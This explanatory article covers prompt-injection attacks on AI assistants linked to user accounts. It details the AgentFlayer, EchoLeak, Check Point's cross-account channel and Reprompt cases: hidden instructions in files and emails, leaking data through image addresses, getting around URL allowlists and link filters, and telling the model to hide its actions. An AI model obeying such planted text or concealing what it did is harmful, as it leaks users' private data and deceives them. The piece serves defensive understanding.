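# How poisoned files and crafted prompts reach accounts linked to AI assistants

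## How can a file give orders to an AI assistant?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot can work inside a person's email, cloud storage and calendar once that person links those accounts. Each assistant is built on a large language model, a program that takes in text and predicts, piece by piece, what text should come next. Prompt injection is text that makes such a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or developer. The term dates from 2022, when most chatbots could do little except reply with text. An assistant that can open a mailbox gives an attacker far more to target, and the attacker may never have to write to the assistant, because a sentence in a document that the user asks about can be enough.

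### What linking an account hands over

A linked account is an email, storage or other account that an assistant may read or act in on the user's behalf. The feature that provides this access is a connector, though product names vary and OpenAI currently calls its connectors "apps". According to OpenAI's help page *Connected apps in ChatGPT*, the user picks a service, signs in to it, then reviews and approves the permissions the app requests. The service then issues a digital key to the assistant's software, which presents the key with each request so the user doesn't have to log in again.

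An assistant linked to an account can usually open about as much as the user can. OpenAI's *Google Drive app and setup in ChatGPT* says that ChatGPT can reach, at most, the files and folders that the Google account can already reach. An employer's administrator can narrow this access, and Google separates permission to read files from permission to change them. But someone ten years into a job may have access to contracts, salary sheets and every folder that a colleague once shared and forgot about.

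A separate setting determines when the assistant must ask for permission. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* lists four levels: ask every time, read freely but ask before making changes, approve low-risk actions automatically, or allow everything. OpenAI marks the last level as an elevated risk and leaves it out of the standard account-wide menu. The levels change only when the assistant asks, and it keeps its access until the user disconnects the account.

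Some users can also set up a task that starts whenever a new Gmail message arrives. Anyone who knows the address can then start the task by sending an email, and can write part of what the assistant reads. The task still pauses before any action that needs approval.

### From request to answer

For example, an events manager asks an assistant to find the latest plan for the summer conference in Google Drive and summarise the next steps. A dozen people can edit that plan, including a caterer from outside the company.

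The assistant's software puts the manager's request at the end of a longer text, which starts with general rules, followed by the developer's instructions and a list of available tools. The model continues this text with a tool call, a short structured line that names the search tool and what to look for. Software outside the model runs the search with the stored key, fetches the plan and adds its contents to the end of the text. The model then processes the whole text again, and this time it continues with the summary.

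OpenAI (2025) published the exact layout for its gpt-oss models, which anyone can download. Every message opens with a marker and the name of a role, and closes with another marker. There are five roles: system, developer, user, assistant and tool. In one example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model calls a weather tool, and the tool returns 20 degrees and sunshine. When the model writes its reply, all of this, including the rules, is in one continuous string. Where instructions conflict, the model should give most weight to the system message and least to tool output.

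The text does carry labels, but the label on the conference plan records only how the text arrived, not who wrote each part. The manager's paragraphs and the caterer's therefore have the same label.

Now suppose the caterer adds a line near the end of the plan asking that any summary put the catering deadline at the top. A colleague would read this as the caterer's request and decide whether to follow it. The model has to work out whether the manager would want it followed. If the summary opens with the catering deadline, the caterer's line has changed the answer the manager gets. That change is harmless, but a line asking the assistant to look up something else in the manager's Drive would reach the assistant in the same way.

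A poisoned file looks like a normal document but carries instructions for the AI assistant, often invisible to people. PDFs suit this because the text that software extracts from them can differ from what appears on the page. In *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, Howard (2026) tested this with a school algebra quiz. One copy had five problems and an optional challenge. A second copy looked the same, but its text layer also held a sixth problem and several requests addressed to AI systems. Howard gave both copies to Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex in fresh sessions, with the same neutral request for a worked answer sheet.

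When given the altered copy, both assistants solved the sixth problem, a quadratic with roots 3 and 8, and noted that it was not on the printed quiz. Neither carried out a hidden request for a cryptographic signature or visibly answered a hidden question about which model it was. Howard ran each assistant only once on each copy, producing four answer sheets, so the test gives no failure rate. It does show that two current assistants recognized a problem as out of place and still solved it.

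### Why the labels do not hold

Conventional software had a similar problem, SQL injection, which developers have largely solved. An attacker types a database command into a field on a web page, and the database runs it. Developers prevent this by passing the command and the user's data separately, so that the database cannot treat the data as a command. In December 2025 David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warned security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* not to expect the same fix for prompt injection. A language model predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word, from all the text before it. Developers can train it to favour some parts of that text over others, but the underlying technology does not distinguish between them, so prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

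In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) measured how much the labels affect a model's internal processing. They wrapped the same passages of ordinary web text in each of the five role labels and trained a simple classifier to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the differences caused by the labels. They then applied it to 200 real conversations in which they had relabelled the users' messages as tool output.

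The models treated text that sounded like a user as the user's, whatever its label. Those messages were labeled as tool output, but across four models the classifier gave them an average probability of 76 to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output.

The same measure predicted how often commands succeeded. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which a web page contained a command to send out a private file. The command succeeded in 2% of the trials where the models registered it least as user text, and in 70% of those where they registered it most. The four models they probed are mid-sized, so the largest commercial models could behave differently.

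Training does help models resist injected commands. In a separate test by Ye and colleagues, plain injected commands worked at most 2% of the time on all but one model. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of against ChatGPT fail because the model refuses. Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external benchmark of indirect prompt injection.

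What the models have learned is disputed. Ye and colleagues argue that they have memorised what known attacks look like but have not learned to tell where an instruction comes from. Their evidence is that human testers who keep adapting their attempts succeed nearly every time against models with near-perfect benchmark scores. If they are right, a low failure rate on familiar attacks is a poor guide to how a model will handle unfamiliar ones.

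### Direct injection, indirect injection and stolen passwords

In direct prompt injection, the attacker types instructions to the assistant. In February 2023, for example, a Stanford student wrote messages that got Microsoft's Bing Chat to disclose its internal guidelines and its code name, Sydney. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts the instructions in material that the assistant reads for its user, such as a file, an email or a web page, and the user is the victim. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate with no access to the recruiter's system hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve them.

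People often confuse both forms with jailbreaking, which means talking a model into producing something its maker forbids. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) objects that developers who think prompt injection means a chatbot giving out a recipe for napalm tend to see it as an embarrassment for the model maker and ignore it in their own products.

The indirect form has been public knowledge since February 2023, when Greshake, Endres and colleagues named it and studied it systematically for the first time in *Not what you've signed up for* (2023). They built mock assistants on OpenAI's models and gave them tools for web search, email, an address book and stored notes, none connected to a real system. In one test, an incoming email made the assistant look through the address book and forward the same email to the contacts in it, whose assistants could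 then be made to do the same.

Greshake and colleagues also tested Bing Chat, which could read whatever page the user had open in the browser. Instructions hidden in the page's source code steered its answers. Bing Chat blocked some prompts when a user typed them but not when they were in a page. The team kept its test pages off the public web, so no outsider ran into them. The method worked less well on GitHub Copilot, a tool that completes programmers' code, where it was much less effective in larger programs.

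Both forms of injection differ from password theft, in which the attacker logs in as the victim, from a device that the service may not recognise. A second login step or a new password can shut that attacker out. In indirect injection, the assistant makes the request with a key that the user granted, so the attacker needs no password and never logs in. The request looks like any other from that assistant to the email or storage service, and changing the password does not remove the poisoned file.

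Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that someone with low privileges can get to act for them. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises developers to plan for the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the model's tools. The attacker has less freedom than a password thief, because the assistant must first read the planted text and may ignore it.

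### Three conditions for a leak

An assistant can follow a stranger's instruction without leaking anything. Willison named three conditions that together let an attacker steal data, the "trifecta" of the title: the assistant has access to private data, it takes in untrusted content (any text or image that an attacker could have created), and it can communicate externally in a way that could send the data out. An exit route is any way for data the assistant has read to reach the attacker.

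OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives an example in which a user asks an assistant to deal with the emails that came in overnight. One of them, from an attacker, tricks the model into searching the mailbox for bank statements and sending them to the attacker. The attack needs only one linked account, because the mailbox holds the statements, strangers can send mail to it, and the assistant can send mail from it.

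An assistant that cannot send mail may still be able to leak data in other ways. Willison lists requests to another web service, loading an image, and showing the user a link to click, since each uses a web address that can contain data. Web searches may also leak data. Greshake and colleagues described in 2023 how search queries could carry a user's name to an attacker, and OpenAI states that ChatGPT may draw on information from linked apps when it composes a search. This ordinary feature gives an attacker a way to extract data only if the attacker can influence the query and see where it goes.

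Willison counted more than a dozen products with this kind of flaw between April 2023 and June 2025. He found that the vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, mostly by blocking the route through which data could leave, while the model remained as likely as before to follow planted instructions. Blocking that route works when one company controls the product, but it does not help a user who combines connectors from several suppliers, one of which reads private files while another fetches web pages.

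The three conditions cover only data theft. An injected instruction can also delete a file or distort a summary without sending any data out. OpenAI uses a broader test, in which the attacker needs both a "source", a way to influence the system, and a "sink", a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Sinks include sending data out and using a tool to change something.

### Demonstration, attempt, confirmed harm

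Reports about these attacks rest on three levels of evidence, which news coverage often fails to distinguish. One is a demonstration, in which researchers show an attack working, normally on their own accounts. Examples include the 2023 tests on mock assistants and the poisoned document that got ChatGPT to search a linked Google Drive. A demonstration shows that a product had a weakness, but not whether any criminal used it.

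An attempt means that someone tried the method on the public. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reported in October 2026 that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as their human readers. These emails prove that the attackers intended to manipulate assistants, but not that any assistant obeyed.

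Confirmed harm means an attack affected real victims, as when attackers took over Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support chatbot. The grades rank attacks by how much is known about them, so a flaw shown only in a demonstration can be more dangerous than one criminals have already used.

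## How did a poisoned document get ChatGPT to search a linked Google Drive?

In August 2025 Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity, an Israeli cybersecurity company, presented an attack called AgentFlayer at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas. A single document made ChatGPT search a linked Google Drive for secret keys and send them to an attacker. Zenity (2025) used the name for a set of attacks that also targeted Microsoft's Copilot Studio, Salesforce's Einstein and the programming tool Cursor, but many news reports used it only for the ChatGPT attack. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer*, a post from the company's research team, describes the ChatGPT attack step by step, including a first attempt that failed.

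### A document about meeting policies

The attacker first has to get text to the model. Zenity Labs relied on people's common habit of uploading documents from many sources to ChatGPT and asking what is in them. The document in the demonstration looked like an official company paper on meeting policies. Schneier (2025), in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs*, quotes a WIRED report that Bargury had hidden a 300-word set of instructions in it, in white text at font size one. A reader would be unlikely to notice the instructions. Software that extracts text for a model generally drops colour and font size, so the model receives the hidden words in the same form as the visible ones.

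The user in the demonstration had linked Google Drive to ChatGPT and kept some API keys in a file there. An API key is a string of characters that a program presents to an online service in place of a password. Anyone who copies the key can usually use the service as the key's owner, and at the owner's expense.

The user uploaded the document and asked for a summary. The hidden text contained instructions for ChatGPT to drop the summary and search the linked Drive for keys, write the keys into the web address of an image, show that image in its answer, and not mention the search. ChatGPT searched the Drive through the connector and found the keys.

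Zenity Labs put these instructions in a story about someone who urgently needed the keys for work. The team considered the story important because ChatGPT is reluctant to handle secrets on request. It published no comparison with a plainer version, so it is unclear how much the story contributed. OpenAI wrote more generally in March 2026 that the most effective attacks increasingly resemble the social engineering that fraudsters use on people. One email that outside researchers reported to OpenAI in 2025 read like a colleague's follow-up about a restructuring, and it worked in half of the tests with one particular user request.

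The attack did not involve breaking into Google. TechSpot reported that Andy Wen, senior director of security at Google Workspace, said the weakness was not specific to Google's platform. Zenity Labs agreed, and said the same method could take data from other linked services, naming GitHub, SharePoint and OneDrive.

The team also considered that a dishonest employee could add hidden text to every shared document within reach, or send colleagues long, official-looking files that they would be tempted to have summarised. Advice to distrust files from strangers would not help much, since these files would come from inside the company.

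### How an image can carry data out

ChatGPT did not have to send an email or contact the attacker. It only had to write an answer with a picture in it.

Chat assistants format their answers with a simple notation, in which a few punctuation marks produce a heading, bold type or a link. The same notation can display a picture from a given web address. As soon as the answer appears, the user's browser or app, not the model, fetches the picture by sending a request to the server named in the address.

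A web address can include extra text, such as search terms or page numbers, after the names of the server and the file. The server receives the whole address, including this text. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that websites also commonly log the addresses that visitors request.

Suppose the secret is the word "marigold". The model writes the address of a picture with "marigold" at the end, and the app requests that address. The server ignores the extra word and returns the picture, but it logs the request, including "marigold". The attacker can later read the word in the log, while the user sees a small picture in the answer. Marketing companies have long used tiny images in emails in much the same way to find out who opened a message.

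Getting data out through an image suits an attacker better than using a link, because a link leaks nothing until someone or something follows it. Zenity Labs credits the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who had already used images to get data out of ChatGPT.

A web address can hold only a limited amount of text. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* noted that the attack could take small amounts of data but not entire documents. This limit would hinder someone trying to steal a hundred-page contract, but it matters much less for API keys, which are short and may give access to a service that holds far more data.

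### Why the address check failed

Zenity Labs' first attempt failed. The image address pointed to a free service that programmers use to test web requests. When the user asked for the summary, no picture appeared and no data was sent out.

OpenAI already knew that images could leak data and had added a check. Before displaying a picture, the ChatGPT app sent the picture's address to an OpenAI service and loaded the picture only if the service classed the address as safe. The testing service's address failed this check, so the picture did not load. The check was an output filter that did not look for the hidden instructions, and it worked even though the model had already obeyed them.

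The researchers then put an ordinary picture in Microsoft's Azure cloud storage and used the picture's address, again with the keys added at the end. This time the address passed the check. Azure can log every request for a customer's stored files, including any text added to the address, so the stolen keys appeared in the researchers' log.

The check seems to have relied on the host's reputation, and Microsoft's is good. But a large cloud host rents space to anyone who opens an account, so the attacker could keep the picture and the log of requests for it at a Microsoft address. The logging was not a flaw in the storage service, since companies have ordinary reasons to want to know who requests their files.

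In January 2026 Willison described the same mistake in Superhuman AI, an email assistant. The assistant accepted images from a Google address used for documents. That address also serves Google Forms, which can store data sent to it in a web address. An email with planted instructions got the assistant to submit the contents of dozens of other messages, including financial, legal and medical ones, to an attacker's form. Superhuman treated the report as urgent and issued a fix.

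In January 2026, OpenAI gave two further reasons why an allowlist of well-known sites is not enough. Many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. A strict list also produces frequent false alarms, and people who see many warnings learn to click through them.

The company described a different check in the same post. It keeps an index of web addresses that its software has found on public pages, without access to users' conversations or accounts. ChatGPT may load an address by itself only if that exact address is in the index. Otherwise, ChatGPT has to try another site, or the user sees a warning that the link may include information from the conversation.

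OpenAI did not present this check as an answer to AgentFlayer, but the address used in that attack should fail it. Even if the image in Azure had been public for years, its address with one person's keys added to the end would be new, whoever runs the host. OpenAI claims only that a public address is "much less likely" to contain private data. The check also doesn't test whether a page is truthful or contains harmful instructions. According to an OpenAI help page, some websites ask the company not to catalogue them, and ChatGPT then asks the user to confirm every link to those sites. A user in a hurry may approve a link without reading it.

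### Uploaded, or only shared?

Descriptions of AgentFlayer differ on what the victim had to do. In Zenity Labs' own post, the user uploads the file to ChatGPT and needs to do nothing else. In the WIRED report that Schneier quotes, the attacker first shares the document to the victim's Google Drive. According to Bargury, who presented the attack, the victim could also have uploaded a compromised file to their own account, the report adds. By his description, either route worked, so the victim did not have to upload anything.

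Sharing the file is easier for the attacker, because anyone can share a Drive file with a stranger whose email address they know. The Jerusalem Post (2025) was probably referring to this when it reported that a hacker needed only the user's email address. The newspaper also described full control over the victim's past and future chats, which goes well beyond the search for keys that Zenity Labs documented in its post.

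However, a shared file does nothing until ChatGPT reads it. The Decoder reported that victims did not have to act at all, but in its own example the user first asks ChatGPT to summarise a recent meeting with someone called Sam, and ChatGPT then follows the hidden instructions in the shared document. A document on meeting policies suits this attack because a search for meeting notes could easily bring it up. TechSpot wrote that the attacker would receive the keys the next time the victim used ChatGPT with connectors switched on. That is probably too strong, because an unrelated request, such as one for a soup recipe, gives ChatGPT no reason to open a file about meetings.

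Security researchers have used "zero-click" for attacks that need nothing from the victim, such as a message that takes over a phone when it arrives. Zenity used the term in that sense in its press release, which promised attacks "without requiring any user action". The Jerusalem Post went further, saying the victim did not need to open a file or take any deliberate action. Zenity Labs' post supports a narrower claim, that no further clicks are needed once the file is in ChatGPT. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* was also more careful, describing the whole set of attacks as needing "little or no" interaction.

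AgentFlayer was zero-click in that the victim never had to click on anything malicious, but they did have to use ChatGPT with Drive linked and make an ordinary request that led it to the poisoned file. Shared files are much harder to guard against than uploaded ones, because users choose the files they upload and can ask where they came from, but may not know that a stranger has shared a file to their Drive.

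### The fix, and whether anyone was harmed

Zenity told OpenAI about the attack before presenting it. The Decoder reported that OpenAI quickly fixed the specific weakness, but that the general method remained possible. TechSpot also reported new measures to block the attack on connectors.

Google also responded, although the attack was on OpenAI's product. TechSpot reported that Google was working on stronger protection to keep its own AI services from following hidden instructions.

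AgentFlayer counts as a demonstration because no report of it names a real victim, and the only data known to have leaked is the data in Zenity's own tests. The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, could easily give readers another impression. Its summary, marked as AI-generated, correctly describes a demonstration by researchers, but the explanation of why the entry is in the database refers to a system whose use "was exploited to cause harm".

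The lack of known victims is fairly weak evidence that nobody used the method, because neither a victim nor Google would have had much reason to report a theft. The victim would have seen an answer with a picture in it, and Google would have seen an authorised request from ChatGPT.

Two months earlier, Aim Labs had disclosed a comparable failure in Microsoft 365 Copilot. In a comment to Hackread's *AgentFlayer 0-click exploit abuses ChatGPT Connectors to Steal 3rd-party app data*, Aim Labs head Itay Ravia called AgentFlayer a subset of the same techniques and predicted that similar weaknesses would appear in other popular assistants.

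### A hidden channel between ChatGPT accounts

Thirteen months after the Black Hat talk, another team got data out of a linked account by sending it through OpenAI's own systems, from one ChatGPT account to another, rather than to an outside web address. Check Point Research, the research arm of an Israeli security company, published the findings on 8 September 2026 in Alexey Bukhteyev's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox*.

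ChatGPT can write and run small programs, for instance to analyse a spreadsheet. It runs them in a container, a closed-off workspace meant for one user only. OpenAI had blocked these containers from connecting directly to the internet and from communicating with other accounts' containers. But programs often depend on ready-made software packages, so OpenAI ran an internal store of packages that all the containers could reach.

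Besides collecting packages from that store, the containers could attach notes to the stored items and read the notes already there, as Divya (2026) explains in *ChatGPT Flaw Could Let Attackers Steal Gmail Data Across User Accounts*. The containers were meant to be isolated from each other, but nothing kept one account's notes separate from another's. Bukhteyev's team wrote a note from a container in one account and read it moments later from a container in a different account. Data too large for one note could be split across several and put back together at the other end.

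The attacker would use prompt injection to make the victim's ChatGPT use a channel of this kind. They would put instructions in a ChatGPT conversation and share it, give the victim a prepared prompt, or set up a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that any user can configure and offer to others. The victim would then use one of these and ask an ordinary question. While answering, ChatGPT would find a task the attacker had left in the shared store, carry it out with the victim's permissions, and leave the result there for the attacker's own ChatGPT session to collect.

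In Check Point's demonstration, a test victim who had linked Gmail to ChatGPT asked a question unrelated to email. ChatGPT answered normally but, in the same turn, retrieved data from the victim's mailbox and passed it to the attacker's session. The only visible sign was a small label, "Talked to Gmail". medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026) also reported that the label appeared only after ChatGPT had read the mail, so the user had no chance to refuse. A setting that requires permission for changes but not for reading would not have helped, because the attack changed nothing in the mailbox.

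The data an attacker could reach depended on which accounts the victim had linked. Besides Gmail, Divya lists Google Drive, Microsoft Teams and GitHub, along with uploaded files and the chat history. Even a person with no linked accounts could have had the contents of their conversation exposed.

AgentFlayer needed a picture, an outside server and an address that passed a check. In this case, the victim's browser loaded nothing from the attacker, so a check on web addresses, including the improved one from January 2026, would have had no suspicious address to examine. The text that the victim opened could also reveal less. According to TechRadar's *A worrying ChatGPT bug let strangers read Gmail messages*, it only had to send ChatGPT to the shared store, which held the actual task. Someone who inspected the shared conversation beforehand might have found an odd instruction to look something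 up, but no mention of Gmail.

Check Point calls an assistant in this position a "coerced insider" because an outsider gets it to misuse its legitimate access. The company warned that other AI platforms might be built the same way. This is plausible because any service that runs code for many customers has to supply them with software, but Check Point's demonstration covered only ChatGPT.

After Check Point reported the problem, OpenAI confirmed that it had taken the internal store out of service. Divya noted that the channel had stopped working by the time Check Point published its report.

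No report names a person whose email was stolen this way. TechRadar's headline suggests that strangers had been reading people's mail, but the article describes Check Point's own test. Check Point told medianet that it had demonstrated the weakness before the activity that later led to a compromise of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and that both cases traced back to the same internal service. If so, that service played a part in a real incident, but this doesn't show that anyone used it to read a stranger's Gmail.

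Check Point published other ChatGPT findings in 2026 that are easy to confuse with this one. Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026), from March, describes how a single malicious prompt could leak messages and uploaded files through a path from the same kind of container to the public internet. Another finding was a way to bypass Lockdown Mode, a more restrictive ChatGPT setting, using web page previews in the desktop app. OpenAI fixed the bypass on 18 September 2026, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *ChatGPT Lockdown Mode Bypass Exfiltrates Chats Without User Interaction* (2026).

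## How did one email get past the safeguards of Microsoft 365 Copilot?

Two months before AgentFlayer, Aim Labs disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant that Microsoft sells to organisations for use in Word, Outlook, Teams and its other office programs. The attack started with an email that the victim did not have to open. Aim Labs called the flaw EchoLeak, and the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists it as CVE-2025-32711. The entry from Spain's national cybersecurity agency, INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. Microsoft had several safeguards against attacks of this kind, and Aim Labs found a way around every one that stood between the email and the attacker's server.

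### How an old email enters a new conversation

When an employee asks Copilot about the company's projects or holiday rules, it first searches the material that the employee can open, including the mailbox, stored files, internal web pages and Teams chats. It then adds the most relevant passages to the language model's input, and the model uses them to answer. Copilot needs this search because Microsoft does not train the model on its customers' files. Engineers call the method retrieval-augmented generation, and Microsoft calls it "grounding".

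Copilot searches by meaning as well as by exact words. In an example from Practical 365's *Deep Dive into Copilot for Microsoft 365*, a user asks for emails about when a flight is due to land, and Copilot may add terms such as "itinerary" and "airport" to the search, which helps if the airline's confirmation never uses the word "land".

Many such systems turn each passage into a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map. Passages on similar subjects lie close together, and the system fetches those nearest to the question. Microsoft has not published the details of how Copilot does this, so Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, assumed that it works roughly this way. A passage's position depends on its subject and not on who sent it, so an email from a stranger can lie right beside the company's own policy on the same subject.

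An attacker still has to guess what the employee will ask, because an email about one subject will come up only for questions close to that subject. Aim Labs got around this with one very long email whose sections were each presented as a guide to a different office matter, such as onboarding new staff or taking leave. Every section contained the same instructions. Copilot handled the sections as separate passages, so the email occupied many places on the map. In Aim's tests, questions on various topics brought it up, though Ravia gives no success rate.

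An employee who asked Copilot about parental leave weeks after the email arrived could have brought the email into the conversation without ever reading it.

Accounts differ on whether the employee had to ask Copilot anything. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, wrote that Copilot scans emails in the background, reads the attacker's message and follows it. In Ravia's more detailed account, the email enters Copilot's context when Copilot retrieves it to answer a question. EchoLeak was therefore zero-click only in the same limited sense as AgentFlayer, since someone who never asked Copilot anything was safe from it.

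The attacker instructed the model to pick out the most sensitive item in the text it already had, so the attacker could not choose a particular file to steal. According to Ravia, this text could include the earlier conversation, whatever Copilot had just fetched, and details such as the names of the user and the organisation. A user's question about a planned merger could therefore have exposed far more than one about parental leave.

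### What each safeguard assumed

Microsoft calls indirect prompt injection a "cross-prompt injection attack", or XPIA. Copilot's input filters should stop injected instructions before the model reads them. These filters are classifiers, programs that learn from examples to sort text into harmful and harmless. Microsoft (2025) describes one of its classifiers, Prompt Shields, which it trains on known injection techniques in several languages and keeps updating.

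The input filter failed because it relied on instructions for an AI looking different from instructions for a person. Aim's email read like an ordinary workplace note telling an employee what to do, so a filter strict enough to stop it would probably have stopped a lot of legitimate email too. Ravia considers this kind of email "inherently difficult" to detect, though not impossible, and points out that good collections of real injections, which are needed to train a classifier, are scarce.

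If an injection got through, Copilot had an output filter that removed links to outside sites from its answers before the user could click them. The filter did not have to recognise the attack, because it should have removed any link to the attacker's server, whatever instructions the model had followed. But the formatting notation allows several ways of writing a link, and the filter recognised only the usual one, so links in other forms stayed in the answer. At this point Aim Labs had an attack that worked if the employee clicked the link.

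The filter had the same gap for pictures, so Aim Labs tried the exit route that AgentFlayer also used, which needs no click.

The browser blocked the picture because Copilot's web page had a content security policy, which is an allowlist of sites from which the browser may load images. The browser enforces this list without a language model, so a crafted prompt cannot make it ignore the list. The list that Aim Labs published has about thirty entries, most of them for Microsoft's own services, and the attacker's server was not among them.

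The allowlist depended on trusted sites returning only their own content, but some of Microsoft's services fetch outside pages on request. The picture's address can point to such a service and name the attacker's server as the page to fetch. The browser then contacts only a permitted site, and the service passes the request on with the stolen text in it. Aim Labs first found a way to do this through SharePoint, but the victim would have had to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A Teams service forwarded requests without an invitation, so the attack no longer needed a click.

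Unlike AgentFlayer, EchoLeak did not require the attacker to store anything at a Microsoft address. Even an allowlist limited to services that only Microsoft controls would have failed if one of those services forwarded requests.

Copilot also names the sources of its answers, which might have led a suspicious employee to the strange email, but the email's instructions were enough to make the model omit it from those sources. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study from George Washington University, adds that the victim would have seen nothing more alarming than a broken link or picture.

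The requirement for user approval did hold. Microsoft's security documentation states that Copilot needs the user's approval for actions that could send content out, such as sending an email, and Reddy and Gujral note that Copilot could not send mail by itself. The attack did not need approval because Copilot treated showing an answer as harmless, even when the answer made the browser contact another server.

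Ravia argues that "prompt injection" is too broad a term to build defences around. He proposes "LLM scope violation" for the central step in EchoLeak, in which text from outside an organisation makes the model use data from inside it without the user's consent. He compares the term to "stack overflow", which names one kind of memory error. Once engineers had singled that error out, they could build a specific protection against it. On this view, the tone of Aim's email matters less than the fact that a stranger's message told the model to use material beyond the message itself. Aim has a commercial interest in the term because it sells a product based on this distinction, but the distinction does give defenders something to check for that clever phrasing cannot easily disguise.

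### From the report to the fix

Aim's researchers spent about three months reverse-engineering Copilot, found the flaw in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Adir Gruss, Aim Security's cofounder and chief technology officer, told Goldman that Microsoft tried a first fix in April but discovered further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the final fix to May. Microsoft applied the fix on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft's notice and Aim's report came out on 11 June.

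Gruss called the five months "on the (very) high side" for such a flaw. By this account, part of the delay came from the flaw's novelty, because it took time to reach the right teams at Microsoft and explain the problem to them.

Microsoft told Goldman that Aim's report had allowed it to fix the flaw "before our customers were impacted". It also stated in its official notice that nobody had exploited the flaw, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*. Aim Labs knew of no affected customers either, though Ravia warned that organisations using Copilot had very likely been at risk until the fix, because no setting would have protected them. Microsoft runs the servers, so it is better placed than anyone to look for traces of an attack, but it did not explain in its statement to Goldman how it had looked.

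EchoLeak's severity score of 9.3 estimates how easily someone could exploit the flaw and how much damage that would do, not whether anyone has done so. Severity scores also depend on the assessor. Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) lists a score of 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database.

### Was it the "first real-world" exploit?

Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft fixed the EchoLeak flaw before publication and that there was no evidence of its use against real victims. Their paper's subtitle calls EchoLeak the "first real-world" exploit of its kind against an AI product in live use, which could easily be misread to mean that criminals had used it. Reddy and Gujral worked only from public material and did not reproduce the attack.

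"Real-world" is a fair description of the target, since Aim Labs attacked the Copilot that companies were using. It is misleading as a description of the attack, because EchoLeak was a demonstration and no data is known to have leaked outside Aim's own tests. The paper also presents EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection being "weaponized" to steal data from a working product, which suggests a malicious attacker, though none is known.

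The description of EchoLeak as a "first" also needs qualifying. Willison called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Greshake and colleagues had steered the answers of the real Bing Chat in 2023, and Microsoft credits Johann Rehberger with reporting a separate leak through images, but gives no date.

Ravia's own claim is narrower. In earlier attacks, according to Ravia, the user had to direct the chatbot to the malicious material, or the attacker could extract only certain kinds of data. Aim's email could sit in the mailbox until any of many ordinary questions caused Copilot to retrieve it. That difference is substantial, and the word "first" is defensible if it refers only to that difference.

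### Keeping outside email out of the answers

Copilot still uses email from strangers to answer questions unless an administrator turns this off. In April 2025, around the time of its first attempt to fix EchoLeak, Microsoft announced that administrators would be able to choose which emails Copilot could use for summaries. *Microsoft Copilot (Microsoft 365)* (Ferreira, 2025) gives a planned release date of June 2025. A control that stops Copilot from using outside email entered public preview in June 2026. Microsoft has since moved its general release from January to June 2027 (*DLP to restrict processing external emails in M365 Copilot and Copilot Chat*, 2026).

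With the control on, Copilot cannot cite, summarise or draw on messages from outside senders, although they stay in the inbox. In a test in Office 365 for IT Pros' *DLP Prevents Microsoft 365 Copilot from Processing External Email* (2026), Copilot could no longer find a message from Google about payments. The block also covers messages that arrived before the administrator switched it on. Otherwise, Copilot could still use an email that an attacker had sent earlier. As a result, an employee may get a different answer to the same question from one day to the next.

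The drawback is that the block also covers email from customers, suppliers and partners. Office 365 for IT Pros suggests applying it only to likely targets, such as executives. It also found that the block treats sister companies as outsiders if they have separate Microsoft 365 set-ups, even where Microsoft's software links them as one organisation. The block does not stop instructions in a shared file or in a message from a colleague's hijacked account.

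Microsoft has added another input filter. Since July 2026, its email security product for larger customers has scanned incoming messages for injected instructions. Microsoft (2026) says the product automatically quarantines the clearest cases before AI tools can process them. An email like Aim's, written as if for a human reader, is unlikely to be among the clearest cases.

### Reprompt

In January 2026, *Reprompt*, by the security company Varonis, described an attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version, in which the attacker put instructions in a link to the genuine Copilot site. A web address can carry a question for an assistant just as it can carry search terms, and according to Microsoft most major assistants accept questions this way. When the victim clicked the link, Copilot carried out the instructions in the victim's logged-in account, as though the victim had typed them.

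Copilot had two protections against sending private data to an outside address. It usually wouldn't open an address without a good reason, and it could remove sensitive data from the address before opening it. Varonis used a pretext to get Copilot to open the address, and found that Copilot removed sensitive data only from the first request. In one test, the researchers had Copilot open the same address twice, with a made-up secret phrase in it. Copilot removed the phrase the first time but not the second. Varonis suspects that the developers had limited the check to keep Copilot fast.

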